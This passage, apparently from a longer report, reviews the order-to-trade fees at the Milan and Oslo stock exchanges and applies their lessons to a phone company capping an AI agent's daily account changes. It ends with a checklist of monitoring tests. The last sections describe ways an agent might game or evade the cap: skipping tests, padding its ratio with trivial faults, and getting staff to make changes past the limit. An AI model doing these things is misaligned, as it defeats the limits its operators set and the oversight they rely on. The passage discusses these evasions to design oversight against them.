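Stock exchanges have experience limiting how often machines act. Trading programs place far more orders than they complete, because they cancel or change orders whenever prices move. This burdens the exchange's computers, and some firms may place orders only to mislead others. In 2012, the exchanges in Milan and Oslo began to charge firms whose orders greatly outnumbered their trades. Friederich and Payne (2015) studied the Italian fee in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, and Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) studied the Norwegian one in *Throttling hyperactive robots*.

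| | Milan | Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 April 2012 | 1 September 2012 |
| Orders per trade without a fee | 100 | 70 |
| Period | One day | One month |
| Orders that count | All | Mainly those that a trader cancels or makes worse within a second |
| Fee per extra order | €0.01 to €0.025, at most €1,000 per firm per day | 0.05 kroner |

The fees were tiny, yet hardly anyone paid them. In Oslo, a trader with 100 trades and 9,000 counted orders in a month would have owed 100 kroner, but the exchange told Jørgensen and colleagues that no trader had yet paid. In Milan, the average number of orders per trade fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or fewer, and revenue from the fee dropped to almost nothing. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms affected feared provoking the regulator into stricter measures.

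Traders in Oslo also seem to have adapted, though the evidence is weaker. Those who placed more than 50 orders per trade in a stock in May had reduced that ratio by 36% on average in September, but among those with lower ratios it rose by 54%. Part of both changes is probably chance, because a trader whose ratio is unusually high or low one month will tend to have a more typical one later.

Friederich and Payne found that the fee clearly harmed trading in Milan. They compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from other eurozone countries, two months before and after the fee began. The quantity on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. Trades moved prices about 45% more than before. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, didn't change significantly. (Jørgensen and colleagues cite the Italian study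 as finding a 15% rise in spreads, but the published paper reports no such rise.) Milan's share of trading in these stocks fell from 81.7% to 78.7%, so some activity moved to exchanges without the fee. But the quantity on offer also fell across all exchanges combined, so much of it disappeared rather than moving elsewhere. Capelle-Blancard (2017), in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, studied a longer period, 2011 to 2013, and found no meaningful impact from the same fee.

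In Oslo, Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks that had many orders per trade with stocks that had few, in May and in September, and found that the fee had no significant effect on spreads, price swings or the quantity on offer. In the analysis with the most controls, the quantity on offer fell by about 48,000 kroner relative to the other stocks, with a margin of error of about 100,000 either way. The average was roughly 290,000 kroner, so the fee could still have caused a fall as large as the one in Milan.

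If the results do differ, the most likely reason is the design of the fees. Many fast traders are market makers, who constantly offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. They have to update their offers whenever prices move. In a study of a Nordic exchange that Friederich and Payne cite, market makers sent more than 80% of the orders from high-frequency traders. A limit that counts every order therefore falls mostly on the firms that make it easy for others to trade. Oslo didn't count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an offer. It also measured the ratio over a month, so a trader could make up for a busy day later.

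The exemptions probably matter more than the longer period. In June 2012, the American trading venue DirectEdge introduced a monthly limit of 100 messages per trade. It dropped the scheme after three months, saying the limit may have discouraged useful orders because it didn't adequately separate them from wasteful ones.

The phone company could make the same mistake. If its cap counted line tests as well as account changes, the agent might skip tests to save actions for changes, and make more wrong changes. If the cap instead limited changes per solved fault, the agent could improve its ratio by solving many trivial faults. Oslo guarded against something similar by ignoring completed orders worth less than 500 kroner in total.

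The European Union has made such limits compulsory for exchanges. MiFID II, the directive that has applied since January 2018, requires exchanges to have systems that limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions, a requirement kept from the 2011 proposal that Friederich and Payne quote. Exchanges must also be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems are close to capacity. The directive doesn't set a ratio, so each exchange has to choose its own. The experience of Milan and Oslo suggests that what the ratio counts may matter as much as the number chosen.

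### A checklist for judging a cap

The figures in this checklist are for the phone company with a cap of 200 changes a day.

| Question | Sign of failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cap change what the agent does? | The agent never comes near 200, and it acted just as often before the cap | Lower the cap, or keep it only as protection against malfunctions |
| Do the changes last all day? | On most days, the agent makes its 200th change before noon | Raise the cutoff as changes run low, or release the allowance gradually |
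| Do the changes go to the best cases? | The average gain is close to the 2.3 points of a lottery instead of 6.5 | Estimate the gains again, or let a separate program rank the reports |
| Does the cap cover all the activity? | The customer database contains more changes than the counter recorded | Make the counter the only route to an account |
| Do staff judge requests for more? | Staff approve nearly everything within seconds | Send them fewer requests, each with the evidence they need |

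A cap may change what an agent does even if it never blocks an action. Nobody in Oslo paid the fee, but some traders seem to have changed their programs to avoid it. The phone company can test whether its cap has a similar effect by raising it to 300 on randomly chosen days without telling the agent in advance. If the agent still makes 150 changes on those days, the cap has no effect on ordinary days.

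The company has to measure the average gain from outcomes, not from the estimates the agent used to choose its cases, because an agent that ranks cases wrongly will still score well on its own estimates. Randomly withholding a few actions gives the company a fair comparison.

Activity outside the cap is harder to spot when a person carries it out. An agent that has used up its allowed changes might write instructions for staff, who make the changes without much thought. The company should therefore compare the number of changes staff make on days when the agent runs out early with the number on other days.

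A high approval rate doesn't prove that staff are careless, because the agent may be asking only when it has a good case. The company can test this by mixing in a few requests that staff should refuse, and blocking those changes even if staff approve them. If staff approve most of these requests too, the agent can in effect make as many changes as it asks for, despite the cap.
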